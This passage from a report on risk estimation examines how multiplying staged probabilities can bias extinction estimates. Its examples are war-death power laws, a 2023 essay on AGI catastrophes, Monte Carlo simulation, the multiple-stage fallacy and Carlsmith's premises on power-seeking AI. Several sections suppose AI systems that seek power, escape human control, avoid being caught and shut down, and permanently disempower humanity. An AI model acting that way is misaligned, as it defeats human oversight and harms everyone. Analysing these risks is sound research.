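Participants made all these forecasts in 2022 and stopped updating them on 31 October, a month before the release of ChatGPT, so their views on AI don't reflect later systems. Grace and colleagues later surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, and ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording, saw at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would cause extinction or something equally bad. But an analyst can't use those answers to update estimates for the last stage, because they combine extinction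 with other outcomes and give no separate figure for catastrophe.

### Extrapolating from past wars

Records of past wars offer an estimate that does not depend on forecasters' intuition. Most wars kill thousands of people and a few kill millions, a pattern that resembles a power law:

P(a war kills at least x people) is proportional to x^(−a)

Very large wars are more likely when the exponent a is smaller. In *Only the Dead*, the political scientist Bear Braumoeller fitted a power law to battle deaths since 1816. His fit gives any new war a 1 in 200 chance of at least 30 million battle deaths, about twice the number in World War II, and a 3 in 10,000 chance of at least eight billion. These figures imply that a is about 0.5, so a war at least twice as large is only about 30% less likely.

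If wars keep starting at the historical average of one every two years, the chance of an extinction-level war between 2023 and 2100 is a little over 1%. This estimate assumes a constant risk, although the great powers have not fought a major war against each other since World War II. At the earlier rate of about two great power wars a century, the chance of going 77 years without one was 21%. If the rate fell by 80% after 1945, the chance was 73%. Someone who began 65% confident that the rate had stayed the same, and otherwise expected the 80% fall, should now be about 35% confident that it stayed the same.

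An analyst can estimate the chance of extinction from war by averaging two cases. If nothing changed in 1945, suppose each war has a 0.06% chance of killing everyone, which is double Braumoeller's figure to allow for civilian deaths. If the world did become more peaceful, suppose that chance is 0.03% and wars are 80% rarer. Giving the first case a weight of 35% and the second 65% produces about a 0.95% chance of extinction by 2100.

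Yet the same kind of data can produce an answer close to zero. World War II, the largest war on record, killed about 3% of humanity, so any estimate for extinction depends on the curve's shape far beyond the data. In the table, each curve starts from about a 1 in 200 chance of 30 million battle deaths, and the last three are invented alternatives to Braumoeller's.

| Shape of the curve beyond 30 million deaths | Chance that a war causes eight billion deaths |
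|---|---|
| The power law continues with a = 0.5 | 3 in 10,000 |
| The exponent rises to 2 | 7 in 100 million |
| a stays at 0.5, but the chance also halves for every 300 million deaths | 3 in a trillion |
| The curve has a limit below eight billion | 0 |

In the third row, the extra halving lowers the probability by only 4% at the size of World War II, and there have been far too few large wars for anyone to detect that difference. At eight billion deaths, it lowers the probability by a factor of about 100 million. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2009) found no statistical reason to prefer a power law for war deaths over some other long-tailed distributions.

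Fitting many types of distribution shows how much the choice of distribution matters. One approach fits 111 types to the share of the world's population that died in battle each year, using the deadliest tenth of the years from 1816 to 2014. Annual shares are more useful than total deaths because eight billion deaths spread over a century would not cause extinction if enough children were born. World population grew by about 5% even during World War II.

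If combatants make up half of all war deaths, the 100 best fits give a median annual chance of extinction of about 1 in 16 trillion. The power law fitted to the same years gives 0.0122% a year, almost the same annual rate as the one behind the 0.95% above. The 1 in 16 trillion and the 0.95% therefore differ mainly because of the shape of the tail, and counting deaths by year rather than by war makes very little difference.

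How an analyst combines the curves matters even more. The mean of the same 100 fits is about 1 in 760 a year, some 20 billion times the median. A few curves with very heavy tails account for almost all of the mean, while the median doesn't depend on how high their predictions are. If the analyst thinks exactly one curve is right and each is equally likely to be, the mean is the correct way to combine them. But equal chances are hard to defend when some curves make implausible predictions.

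The power law also makes one of these predictions. With a = 0.5, a war that had already killed 800 million people in battle would have a 32% chance of going on to kill eight billion. In the tournament, even the public's forecasts implied only a 20% chance for a nuclear catastrophe. The formula treats the last 800 million deaths much like the deaths of soldiers at the front, although the people still alive by then would include islanders and remote farmers whom no army had a reason to attack.

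The median, by contrast, implies near-certainty that a future war would leave survivors, which these records can't justify. Nuclear weapons did not exist for most of the period, and the dataset recognizes only 23 states in 1816, nearly all of them European. Suppose an analyst gives the power law only a 1% chance of being right and assumes that extinction is impossible under every other curve. The chance of extinction through war over 77 years is then about 1 in 11,000, compared with about 1 in 200 billion from the median.

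## Multiplying stages that are uncertain and linked

Multiplying the probabilities of the stages gives the right probability of extinction only if each one is conditional on the earlier stages having happened. An analyst who takes the probabilities from several sources may not know whether they are. One published estimate shows enough of its working for a reader to check this.

### A complete estimate from 2023

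In 2023, a team entered the essay *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* in a contest run by Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk. The team wanted to compare the existential risk from losing control of AGI with the existential risk from AGI that people still control, which could, for instance, help someone engineer a pandemic or make a nuclear war more likely.

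The calculation starts with two forecasts from the *Ragnarök Question Series* on Metaculus, a website where anyone can publish predictions. In May 2023, forecasters gave a 38% chance that the world's population would fall by at least 10% within some five-year period before 2100. They gave a 46% chance that such a catastrophe, if it happened, would be due to a failure of AI. The calculation also uses a 65% chance of AGI by 2070, taken from a model by the researcher Ajeya Cotra.

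| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 38% × 46% | 17% |
| AI catastrophe, given AGI by 2070 | 17% ÷ 65% | 26% |
| Existential catastrophe through loss of control, given AGI by 2070 | 26% × 22% | 5.7% |
| Existential catastrophe through other AI causes, given AGI by 2070 | 26% × 23% | 6.0% |

The arithmetic is right apart from some early rounding, without which the 26% would be 27%.

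The 22% and 23% come from an event tree that begins with an AI catastrophe. The tree splits according to how fiercely companies and states compete, how quickly AI improves, whether one AGI or several exist, and whether the AI tries to do what its operators want. This gives 16 branches. The branch with intense competition, fast improvement, a single AGI and a misaligned one has a probability of 60% × 50% × 60% × 70%, or 12.6%. For each branch, the team guessed how likely the catastrophe was to involve loss of control and how likely humanity was to recover. Weighting the branches by their probabilities gave these shares of all AI catastrophes:

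| | Loss of control | Other causes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity does not recover | 22% | 23% | 45% |
| Humanity recovers | 13% | 42% | 55% |
| Total | 35% | 65% | 100% |

The team concluded that the two sources of existential risk are about equally large and that Open Philanthropy should pay more attention to the second.

The team's summary differs slightly from the results of multiplying out its published tree. The branches imply a 50% chance of a single AGI and a 42% chance of fast improvement, but the summary gives 54% and 40%. Both give 64% for misaligned AI.

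### What each number is conditional on

The essay labels the 22%, and later the 5.7%, as the probability of existential catastrophe *given* loss of control. Both labels are wrong. The 22% is the joint probability that an AI catastrophe involves loss of control *and* leaves humanity unable to recover. Dividing it by the 35% of catastrophes that involve loss of control gives the conditional probability, which is 22 ÷ 35, or 63%. For catastrophes with other causes, the conditional probability is 23 ÷ 65, or 35%.

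The wrong label doesn't change the team's totals, since 26% × 35% × 63% is still 5.7%, but it could mislead someone who borrowed the number. An analyst who put the chance of a loss-of-control catastrophe at 10% and multiplied by 22% would get 2.2%, when the team's views imply 6.3%. The correct figures also imply that the team thinks a catastrophe is almost twice as likely to be permanent if it involves loss of control. The two totals are nearly equal because the team thinks the other kind of catastrophe is almost twice as common.

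Dividing by 65% is a bigger problem. The 17% covers every AI catastrophe by 2100, including any in worlds where AGI arrives in 2080 or not at all. By dividing the whole 17% by 65%, the team assumed that all these catastrophes happen in worlds with AGI by 2070, which gives 26%, the highest figure its inputs allow. If a fifth of them happen in other worlds, the chance of catastrophe given AGI by 2070 is 13.6% ÷ 65%, or 21%, and the 5.7% falls to 4.6%. If AGI by 2070 made no difference to the risk, the chance would be 17%.

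The division also gives misleading results if an analyst updates only one input. Anyone who becomes much more confident that AGI will arrive by 2070 should probably raise the 17% too. If they raise the probability of AGI to 95% but keep the 17%, the result falls to 18% (17% ÷ 95%), as if greater confidence in AGI's arrival made AGI safer.

Some of the events don't quite match either. The 26% includes only catastrophes that kill at least 10% of people, but the team's list of other causes includes lasting totalitarian rule, which might kill far fewer. In the forecasting question, a catastrophe counts as caused by AI only if it results mainly from deploying AI systems. Forecasters might well have counted a nuclear war that AI made somewhat more likely as a nuclear catastrophe. If so, the 26% leaves out some of the wars the team wanted to include in its 65%.

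The team checked its result against a third forecast, which gave a 68% chance that an AI catastrophe would kill at least 95% of humanity. Multiplying 17% by 68% gives 12%, which is close to the team's total of 11.7% for both sources only because the two figures rest on different assumptions. Only the 11.7% is conditional on AGI by 2070. With the same condition, the forecasters' figure would be 26% × 68%, or 18%.

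### The forecasts since 2023

All of these inputs are single numbers, and the team says that using ranges might change the results enough to overturn its conclusion. The numbers themselves have also changed. The forecast for Tamay's question *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%* (2018) had slipped from 38% to 35% by August 2025. The chance that AI would be the cause had fallen from 46% to 25% on Metaculus by June 2026, with 468 people forecasting.

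With these values, the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is 35% × 25%, or about 9%, and the chance given AGI is 13.5%. The final figures fall by roughly half, to 3.0% for loss of control and 3.1% for other causes. Their ratio stays the same because the first part of the calculation multiplies both. The team defended its recommendation with this point, since the recommendation depends on how the two sources compare.

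The forecast that an AI catastrophe would kill at least 95% of people has dropped even further on Metaculus, from 68% to 30%. Together, the three newer forecasts imply a 2.6% chance of near-extinction through AI by 2100, compared with 12% in 2023. This decline is weak evidence that the risk itself has fallen, because the questions stay open until 2100, so no forecaster yet knows whether they were accurate, and the people answering in 2026 may differ from those who answered in 2023.

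Forecasters also disagreed widely. The site gave a range of 10% to 60% for the 35% forecast. An earlier forecast of 30% for AI as the cause had a range of 10% to 66.6% on Metaculus. A forecaster at the bottom of both ranges would put the chance of an AI catastrophe given AGI at 1.5%, and one at the top would put it at 61%. After the team's remaining steps, these would become 0.3% and 13.5% chances of existential catastrophe through loss of control.

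Combining the lowest answers with each other and the highest answers with each other may be reasonable, because the two answers may be linked. A person who expects a catastrophe this century may expect it *because* of AI, and then both answers will be high. If the answers were unrelated, few people would be at the same end of both ranges.

### One condition behind every stage

The stages of a path can also share a cause. Suppose a path to extinction has four stages, and an analyst isn't sure how well the world would cope with any of them. In a fragile world, governments distrust one another, warning systems are poor and AI developers cut corners, so each stage has a 60% chance of following from the one before. In a robust world, each has a 10% chance. The analyst thinks the two worlds are equally likely.

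The average chance for each stage is 35%. Multiplying that average across all four stages gives 1.5%, which is too low. In the fragile world, the chance of all four stages is 60% × 60% × 60% × 60%, or 13%. In the robust world, it is 10% × 10% × 10% × 10%, or 0.01%. The average of these two results is 6.5%, more than four times the first answer.

The 35% figure is right only for the first stage. Each stage that happens is evidence that the world is fragile, which makes the next stage more likely.

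| Stage | Chance that the world is fragile, given the earlier stages | Chance of this stage, given the earlier stages | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 35% | 35% |
| Second | 86% | 53% | 18.5% |
| Third | 97% | 59% | 10.9% |
| Fourth | 99.5% | 60% | 6.5% |

In the second row, the first stage happens in 60% of fragile worlds and 10% of robust ones, so 60 of every 70 worlds where it happens are fragile, or 86%. The chance of the second stage is then 86% × 60% plus 14% × 10%, or 53%.

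Within each world in this example, no stage makes the next more likely. The stages are linked only because the analyst doesn't know which world this is. An analyst who correctly decides that one event wouldn't cause another can therefore still get the wrong answer. To estimate the fourth stage, it helps to imagine having lived through the first three. Someone who had seen an AI-enabled attack, a great power war and a nuclear exchange would no longer think there was an even chance that the world was robust.

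One stage can also make the next less likely. If an AI disaster frightened governments into agreeing on strict controls, the chance of the second stage might fall from 35% to, say, 20%. The chance of the first two stages both happening would then be 7%, compared with 12% if they were unrelated.

The 2023 estimate may contain a mistake of this kind. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* gives a 60% chance of intense competition and says that every branch of its tree assumes an AI catastrophe. But the evidence for the 60% includes the short gaps between rival AI models and US limits on chip sales to China. This evidence shows how likely competition is in general, not how likely it is given a catastrophe. If competition doubles the risk of catastrophe, a 60% chance of intense competition beforehand becomes a 75% chance once a catastrophe has happened. The team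 thinks that competition makes both loss of control and a permanent catastrophe more likely, so this correction would raise the 5.7%.

One remedy is to put the common cause at the start of the event tree. The National Academies point out that events in the tree don't have to be in chronological order, because each probability is conditional on the events before it. An analyst can first split the tree into fragile and robust worlds, then estimate all four stages separately in each and add up the results. The 2023 team did something similar by using competition and the other three conditions to estimate both loss of control and recovery.

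### Common-cause failure in nuclear reactors

Nuclear engineers have dealt with this problem for decades. The National Academies describe the 1975 US Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400) as one of the first uses of probabilistic risk assessment on an engineered system. The study brought fault trees and event trees into nuclear safety.

A reactor has spare pumps, generators and valves so that one breakdown does not cause an accident. Suppose a pump fails once in every 1,000 times that operators need it. If two pumps fail independently, both will fail once in a million times. But suppose 5% of pump failures have a cause that disables every pump at once, such as a flood or a mistake by the crew that maintains them all. Both pumps will fail about once in 20,000 times, which is 50 times as often.

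A third pump hardly helps, because the flood disables it too. The chance of total failure stays at about one in 20,000, whereas it would fall to one in a billion if the pumps were independent. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one event disables several components. At Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011, a tsunami knocked out almost all the emergency generators.

The National Academies say that the probability at the top of a fault tree has to account for outside events and human errors that affect several components. Engineers can look for these by asking what each component depends on, and can check their estimates against records from many reactors. Analysts of AI risk have no comparable records, but they can ask the same question. For example, if a path to extinction requires a crisis hotline, a warning system and a cautious president all to fail, they could ask whether one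 cyberattack could cut the hotline, feed false data to the warning system and leave the president only minutes to decide.

### How errors grow

Even an analyst who has allowed for every common cause will get some of the probabilities wrong. Suppose the estimate for each of the four stages in the report's first invented example could easily be three times too high or too low. The product of those estimates was 0.002%, or one in 50,000.

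If all four errors go in the same direction, the product is wrong by a factor of 3 × 3 × 3 × 3, or 81. The true figure could be as high as one in about 600 or as low as one in four million. If the errors are independent, some estimates will be too high and others too low, so the errors will partly cancel. The typical error in the product is then a factor of 9, which gives a range from about one in 5,600 to one in 450,000.

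For *n* stages that could each be wrong by a factor of *k*, the general formulas are:

Independent errors: *k* to the power of √*n*

Errors that all go the same way: *k* to the power of *n*

The square root appears because multiplying numbers adds their logarithms, and the typical size of a sum of independent errors grows with the square root of the number of errors. Going from four stages to nine would raise the factor from 9 to 27 if the errors are independent, and from 81 to almost 20,000 if they are fully correlated. These factors apply only to fairly small probabilities, since a stage with a 60% chance cannot be three times as likely.

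When one person makes all the guesses, the errors tend to go in the same direction. An analyst who overestimates how sensible governments are will put the chances of war, nuclear use and reckless AI deployment all too low. The 2023 team mentions that reviewers of Joe Carlsmith's six-step report on AI risk reached totals that differed by a factor of about a million, although they all used the same steps. A tenfold disagreement at each step is enough to produce that gap if the same reviewer always gives the higher estimate.

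### Monte Carlo simulation

Monte Carlo simulation carries this uncertainty through to the final answer. The analyst chooses a range of values for each stage, instead of one number, and says how likely each value is. A computer picks a value for every stage at random, multiplies them and records the product. It repeats this thousands of times, and the spread of the products shows how uncertain the final answer is.

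The two-world example can be worked out by hand. Suppose first that the analyst forgets the common cause and has the computer draw 60% or 10% separately for each stage.

| Stages for which the computer picks 60% | Share of runs | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Four | 6.25% | 13% |
| Three | 25% | 2.2% |
| Two | 37.5% | 0.36% |
| One | 25% | 0.06% |
| None | 6.25% | 0.01% |

The median product is 0.36%, but the mean is 1.5%, about four times as high. More than half of the mean comes from the one run in 16 in which every stage gets 60%. A gap like this is normal when multiplying uncertain numbers, because the products can't fall below zero, so the low ones are close together while a few are much higher.

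To estimate the chance of the disaster, the analyst needs the mean risk. Suppose there are 1,600 planets whose risks follow the table. About 100 of them have a 13% risk, and about 13 of those suffer the disaster. Another 400 have a 2.2% risk, which adds about nine disasters, and the rest add two or three. The total is about 24 disasters on 1,600 planets, or 1.5%. An analyst who used the median risk would expect only six.

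But 1.5% is still the wrong answer for the original example, because the computer treated the stages as unrelated. If it first picks a fragile or a robust world and then uses that world's chances for all four stages, half of the runs give 13% and half give 0.01%. The mean is then 6.5%, as it should be. For any two uncertain stages with chances *x* and *y*, the rule is:

mean of *x* × *y* = (mean of *x*) × (mean of *y*) + covariance of *x* and *y*

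The covariance measures how much the two chances rise and fall together. For the first two stages of the example, it is 6.25 percentage points. Adding that to 35% × 35%, or 12.25%, gives the 18.5% in the earlier table. If the covariance is zero, putting ranges around the numbers doesn't change the mean. A simulation with independent stages can therefore show how uncertain a total is, but it can't correct the total for a common cause that the analyst left out.

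### Simulating the risk from AI

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (Bates, 2022) uses simulation to argue that people who worry about AI overestimate the danger. Bates asked readers of websites where people discuss AI risk to estimate the probability of each of Carlsmith's six steps. Of the 42 who answered, 14 described themselves as at least marginally expert. Multiplying the average answers gave an 18.7% chance that, if someone builds AGI, an AI beyond human control would cause an existential catastrophe. When Bates asked for that chance directly, the average answer was 23.2%.

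Bates then ran 5,000 simulations. In each one, the computer picked a random respondent's answer for each step separately and multiplied the six answers. About half of the products were below 3%, and around 5% were 50% or more. Bates's headline figure was 1.6%, less than a tenth of the 18.7%.

As Bates explains, a high answer cannot make up for a low one. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% multiply to 1.3%, and a sixth step at 100% does not raise that figure. With six steps and a wide range of answers, most runs include at least one low answer.

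This explanation is correct, but it does not show that the risk is 1.6%. That figure is a geometric mean, an average that very small values pull down sharply. In the two-world example, the geometric mean of 13% and 0.01% is 0.36%, although the chance of the disaster is 6.5%. The ordinary mean of Bates's simulations was about 9.6%. Bates accepts that people could argue for a different average and would prefer readers to look at the whole spread of results.

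Mixing answers at random also lowered the result. Suppose one respondent gives 20% at every step and another gives 95%. Their totals are 0.006% and 74%, with a mean of 37%. If the computer mixes their answers at random, the mean is only 3.6%, because nearly every run includes some of the first person's low numbers. Mixing makes sense if the two people have unrelated reasons for each answer, but much less sense if one of them is just more worried about AI.

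In Bates's survey, keeping each person's six answers together gives a mean of about 17%, compared with 9.6% after mixing answers from different people. Some respondents skipped questions, which may explain part of the gap. Bates acknowledges that the method is "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters".

Other researchers later built an interactive software model of Carlsmith's steps and used it to test how uncertainty about each step affects the total. They started from Carlsmith's original numbers, which give 5%, and gradually made each one more uncertain. The median total fell to about 0.75%, but the mean barely moved. The mean fell slightly only because they had held each step's median constant instead of its mean. They concluded that the fall in risk was an illusion. Their model treats the steps as independent, so it does not measure how much a common cause would add to the total.

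Bates borrowed the method from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why humans have seen no sign of aliens when the galaxy seems to have room for so many. The method works there because the average number of civilizations isn't enough to work out the chance that there are none. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the galaxy contains 1,000 other civilizations or none. The average is 500, but there is a 50% chance that humans are alone, so seeing no sign of aliens shouldn't be surprising. The overall risk from AI, however, is simply the average of the possible risks. If the coin toss decides whether that risk is 20% or zero, the chance of disaster is 10%.

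The spread of results can still help people decide what to study. If half of the plausible combinations of answers give a risk below 3% and a few give more than 50%, finding out which are closer to the truth could be very valuable. Bates found that one of the most informative questions was whether an AI that had begun to misbehave could gain enough power to disempower humanity. Self-described experts also differed most from the whole group on this question. Their average answer was 76%, compared with 57% for the whole group.

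## Checking whether dividing into stages has biased the total

Critics of staged estimates think dividing an event into stages often biases every guess in the same direction, so the errors can't cancel.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. Silver divided the campaign into six stages and gave Trump at best a 50% chance of passing each one. Multiplying six 50% chances gives 1.6%. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's figures for the other two implied a 25% chance of the nomination, but the odds on prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, implied about 75%.

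Yudkowsky uses this case to illustrate the multiple-stage fallacy, which has three parts:

- **Failing to condition.** Silver probably pictured the Trump of 2015 collecting delegates, when the later stages called for a Trump who had already won several primaries. Yudkowsky thinks that even people who know they should condition on the earlier stages change their minds too little, because an imagined surprise affects them less than a real one.
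- **Avoiding extreme probabilities.** The market's figure might have meant an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and a 90% chance at the convention after that. Both would have sounded overconfident in 2015. But someone who never goes above 80% can't give a ten-stage event more than an 11% chance.
- **Ignoring other routes.** Some stages may be unnecessary. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry on an explanatory website, points out that Trump won so many delegates in the fifth stage that the convention fight in the sixth never took place.

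People who want a low answer can also list more stages. Yudkowsky advises against the whole style of reasoning.

Avoiding extremes can also raise the total, because it pulls low probabilities up as well as high ones down. Trump's chances in the last two stages were high, but many stages on a path from an AI attack to extinction have low probabilities. The report's first invented example used 10%, 5%, 20% and 2%, which multiply to 0.002%. If those figures were right, an analyst who moved each one a little towards the middle, to 15%, 10%, 25% and 5%, would get 0.019%, which is more than nine times too high.

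### What one failed forecast can prove

Silver's 2% estimate became a standard example because Trump won, but events with a 2% chance happen one time in 50. If a forecaster gives 50 outsiders in different elections a 2% chance each and one of them wins, the forecasts as a group were accurate, although critics could make the forecaster look foolish by quoting only the forecast for the winner.

The March comparison is better evidence because it tests the later stages instead of the outcome. But by March, traders knew *how* Trump had passed the first four stages, while an August estimate had to cover every way he might pass them. Suppose he had been equally likely to reach March as a strong favourite with a 75% chance or as a weakened candidate with a 25% chance. The right August estimate for the last two stages together would then have been 50%, which is twice what Silver's numbers implied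 but well below the market's 75%.

Those two stages also explain only part of the low total. Raising their combined probability from 25% to 75% raises Silver's estimate from 1.6% to 4.7%. Anyone who thinks Trump had a 20% chance in August must also dispute the first four stages. Later in the campaign, Silver gave Trump a low chance even without using stages, putting the odds above zero but considerably below 20%, according to Business Insider's *Nate Silver: "We basically got the Republican race wrong"*. Some of the error therefore probably came from misjudging Trump.

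### Kaufman's defence

Yudkowsky's other example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics would work, meaning that doctors could one day revive people frozen after death. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman (2016) replies that he had conditioned each probability on success at the earlier steps. For instance, he thought it unlikely that a simulated brain would cost too much to run, because a society able to scan one would probably have very cheap computers. He had left out other routes because he thought them far less likely, and he had wanted cryonics to work.

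Kaufman concedes that it is hard to imagine having seen several surprising successes. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post showed how this difficulty could affect the cryonics estimate. Kaufman's figures implied about a 3% chance that a person would be successfully frozen and kept frozen. If that happened, one likely explanation would be that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would make most of the later failures less likely too.

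The multiplication is exact by the chain rule, although the name "fallacy" can suggest otherwise, so a critic has to say which input is wrong and why. Kaufman also points out that businesses use the method successfully. An online shop can estimate its sales by multiplying its number of visitors by the share who look at a product, the share of those who put it in their basket, and the share of those who pay. The shop can measure each share from thousands of people who reached that step, but nobody has observed how governments respond to a major AI-enabled attack. The shop's success therefore supports the arithmetic but doesn't show that people can estimate conditional probabilities well without such data.

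Another commenter recalled that the best participants in a forecasting project divided questions into stages all the time. This evidence is more relevant, because those forecasters also had to imagine what would happen. Kaufman asks for more examples of the method succeeding and failing, which would be more informative than arguments over one election.

### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022) estimates the probability that AI systems will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. It considers systems that outperform the best humans at tasks such as research, strategy or hacking, make and carry out plans, and understand how gaining power would help them. No outcome can yet test the estimate, but many people have answered Carlsmith's questions, so their answers are useful for studying the method.

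Twelve reviewers gave their own estimates, including Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. A group of superforecasters later answered the same questions, and the table shows their median estimates from May 2023. Each estimate assumes that the premises above it are true.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Soares |
|---|---|---|---|
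| People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 80% | 85% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | 58% | 90% |
| Some systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 95% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5% | 95% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 100% |
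| Product | 5% | 0.2% | 69% |
| Overall estimate | 5%, later above 10% | 1% | Above 77% |

Carlsmith published the 5% estimate in 2021 and announced the increase in May 2022, without giving new figures for the premises. He had already called 5% a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true, and said he would add a percentage point or two for such cases. His totals ranged from about 1% to 40% when he used low and then high figures for every premise.

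The reviewers' overall estimates ranged from 0.00002% to above 77%, and half were 2% or lower. The reviewer with the lowest estimate gave the third premise a 0.1% chance and disempowerment a 0.5% chance. The low result came mostly from those two figures rather than from multiplying moderate guesses.

The superforecasters, too, were willing to give an extreme answer. Their probabilities for the first three premises multiply to 42%, compared with Carlsmith's 21%, but their last three multiply to only 0.5%, compared with his 25%. The largest gap is on disempowerment, which they put at 5% and he put at 40%. A critic who blames the multiple-stage fallacy for their low total would have to argue that they failed to picture the world described by the earlier premises. In that world, safe AI is hard to build, people have deployed unsafe AI anyway, and it has already done a trillion dollars of damage.

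The superforecasters' record on AI gives some reason to doubt their estimates. Participants in the 2022 tournament underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters underestimated it more than the others, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Correcting this error in the first premise alone would make little difference. Raising that premise's probability to 100% takes Carlsmith's total from 5.1% to 7.9% and the superforecasters' product from 0.21% to 0.26%. Faster progress would matter more if it left people less time to respond after the first failures, because that would raise the chance of disempowerment.

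### Why the superforecasters' numbers do not multiply to their total

The superforecasters' answers give mixed evidence on whether dividing the question into stages lowered their estimate. Their overall answer of 1% is about five times the product of their medians for the stages, which suggests that it did. But when 21 of them first answered, working separately, their medians for the stages multiplied to 0.9%, three times their median overall answer of 0.3%.

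Like the ratios of medians from the 2022 tournament, a product of medians need not match anyone's view, and it can be too low or too high. Suppose one forecaster gives two stages probabilities of 90% and 20%, another gives 20% and 90%, and a third gives 20% and 20%. The median for each stage is 20%, so the product of the medians is 4%, although two of the three forecasters have a total of 18%. If they instead gave 1% and 80%, 80% and 1%, and 50% and 50%, the product of the medians would be 25%, although two of the three would have a total of 0.8%.

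In the first round, at least 12 of the 21 gave an overall answer that matched the product of their own six numbers, apart from rounding. They had probably just multiplied them, in which case their overall answers were not a separate check on the stages. Two others gave overall answers of 5% and 15%, although their six numbers multiplied to 0.007% and 0.4%. Each had given the same figure for disempowerment as for the overall risk. They may have read the disempowerment question as one about the total risk, in which case their numbers should not have been multiplied together.

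The superforecasters also answered a version with only two stages. They gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070 and, if it arrived by then, a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe through loss of control by 2200. These multiply to 2.4%, more than ten times the product of the six medians. But the two-stage version allows another 130 years for a catastrophe, so we can't tell how much of the increase comes from using fewer stages.

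### Whether survival also needs many things to go right

Each of Carlsmith's premises describes something that has to happen for AI to cause a catastrophe. Soares objects that framing the stages this way lowers the total, because people who want to look reasonably uncertain will give each stage about 50%. That leads to 1 in 64 with six stages and 1 in 8 with three. Carlsmith also wrote a positive version, in which he estimated the chance that each premise would be false, and got a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe. Soares says this doesn't help, because any one of the six good outcomes is enough for survival, so guesses of 50% would still put the chance of survival at 63 in 64.

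Soares suggests listing what humanity needs to survive. His example has three conditions: at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and researchers who handle safety seriously and competently. Someone trying to sound moderate might give these 50%, 75% and 60%, which multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival. The same cautious way of guessing, when applied to conditions for survival, therefore gives a 77.5% chance of catastrophe.

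Carlsmith replies that humanity might survive even if one or more of the three conditions were missing. If it had a 40% chance of surviving in that case, the total chance of survival would be 22.5% plus 40% of 77.5%, or 53.5%. Soares's example ignores these other routes to survival. Yudkowsky warns about the same mistake, but here it makes catastrophe look more likely. Carlsmith adds that some events do require many things to happen, and multiplying is reasonable for these, as when estimating the chance of winning the lottery, being attacked by a shark and being struck by lightning on the same day.

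Eli Lifland, a reviewer who put the risk at 30%, argues that humanity has to reach a situation in which nobody will deploy AI that takes over, but that people who go through Carlsmith's premises may picture only one system or one developer. If 20 developers each had an independent 5% chance of deploying AI that takes over, the chance that at least one did so would be 64%.

Carlsmith accepts that his report could have stressed this more, but he thinks that estimating the chance of a good future would raise too many other questions, such as whether people would misuse safe AI. His fourth and fifth premises already cover all deployed systems together, so a reader who answers them as written should include all 20 developers. Lifland may still be right that many readers forget to.

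### Whether people really condition on the earlier stages

A 2023 analysis found that reviewers who gave a high probability to one premise tended to give high probabilities to others. For example, reviewers who expected safe AI to be hard to build also seemed more likely to expect disempowerment. By the analysis's own account, these statistics deserve almost no trust. There were only about a dozen reviewers, the same people's answers went into every comparison, and one very worried reviewer could make many of the correlations positive at once. Soares had also merged several premises, so some of his numbers had to be filled in.

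A reliable correlation would suggest that a general outlook affects all of a person's answers, though it wouldn't show that any one reviewer had failed to condition on the earlier premises. The effect of outlook matters to an analyst who doesn't know whose outlook to trust. Soares's numbers give the first four premises a 73% chance of all being true, and the superforecasters' medians give them 10%. If all four came true, an analyst who had trusted both equally should give Soares's view a weight of 87%. The chance of disempowerment would then be 84%, compared with 50% from a simple average of their answers. The evidence for a fragile world in the previous section's example built up in the same way.

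In a more recent dispute, a blogger called Bentham's Bulldog reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and estimated a 2.6% risk from five stages:

- People build superintelligent AI (90%).
- Ordinary training fails to make it safe (30%).
- Better methods also fail (30%).
- People don't catch the AI misbehaving and shut it down in time (40%).
- The AI is able to defeat humanity (80%).

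The blogger knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and said that he or she had allowed for the earlier failures in choosing each number. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares also work, replies that saying so is not enough. The third number, the chance that better methods fail after ordinary training has failed, is hard to judge from outside. If ordinary training had failed, the problem would probably be harder than people had thought, so better methods would be more likely to fail too. The blogger gives both steps a 30% chance of failure. That could still be right if the better methods were much better, but if the third number should be 60%, the total doubles to 5.2%.

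Harms also objects that the five stages leave out people who deliberately use an obedient AI to do harm. The blogger had estimated that risk separately at 8%, about three times the 2.6% from the five-stage calculation. A reader who took 2.6% as the total risk from AI would miss most of the risk the blogger estimated.

### Two experiments that point in opposite directions

Psychologists have found that people judge a scenario differently depending on how much of it they see. In July 1982, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance that both the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would completely suspend relations that year. Both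 events together can't be more likely than the suspension alone, but the second group's average estimate was 0.47%, while the first group's was 0.14%.

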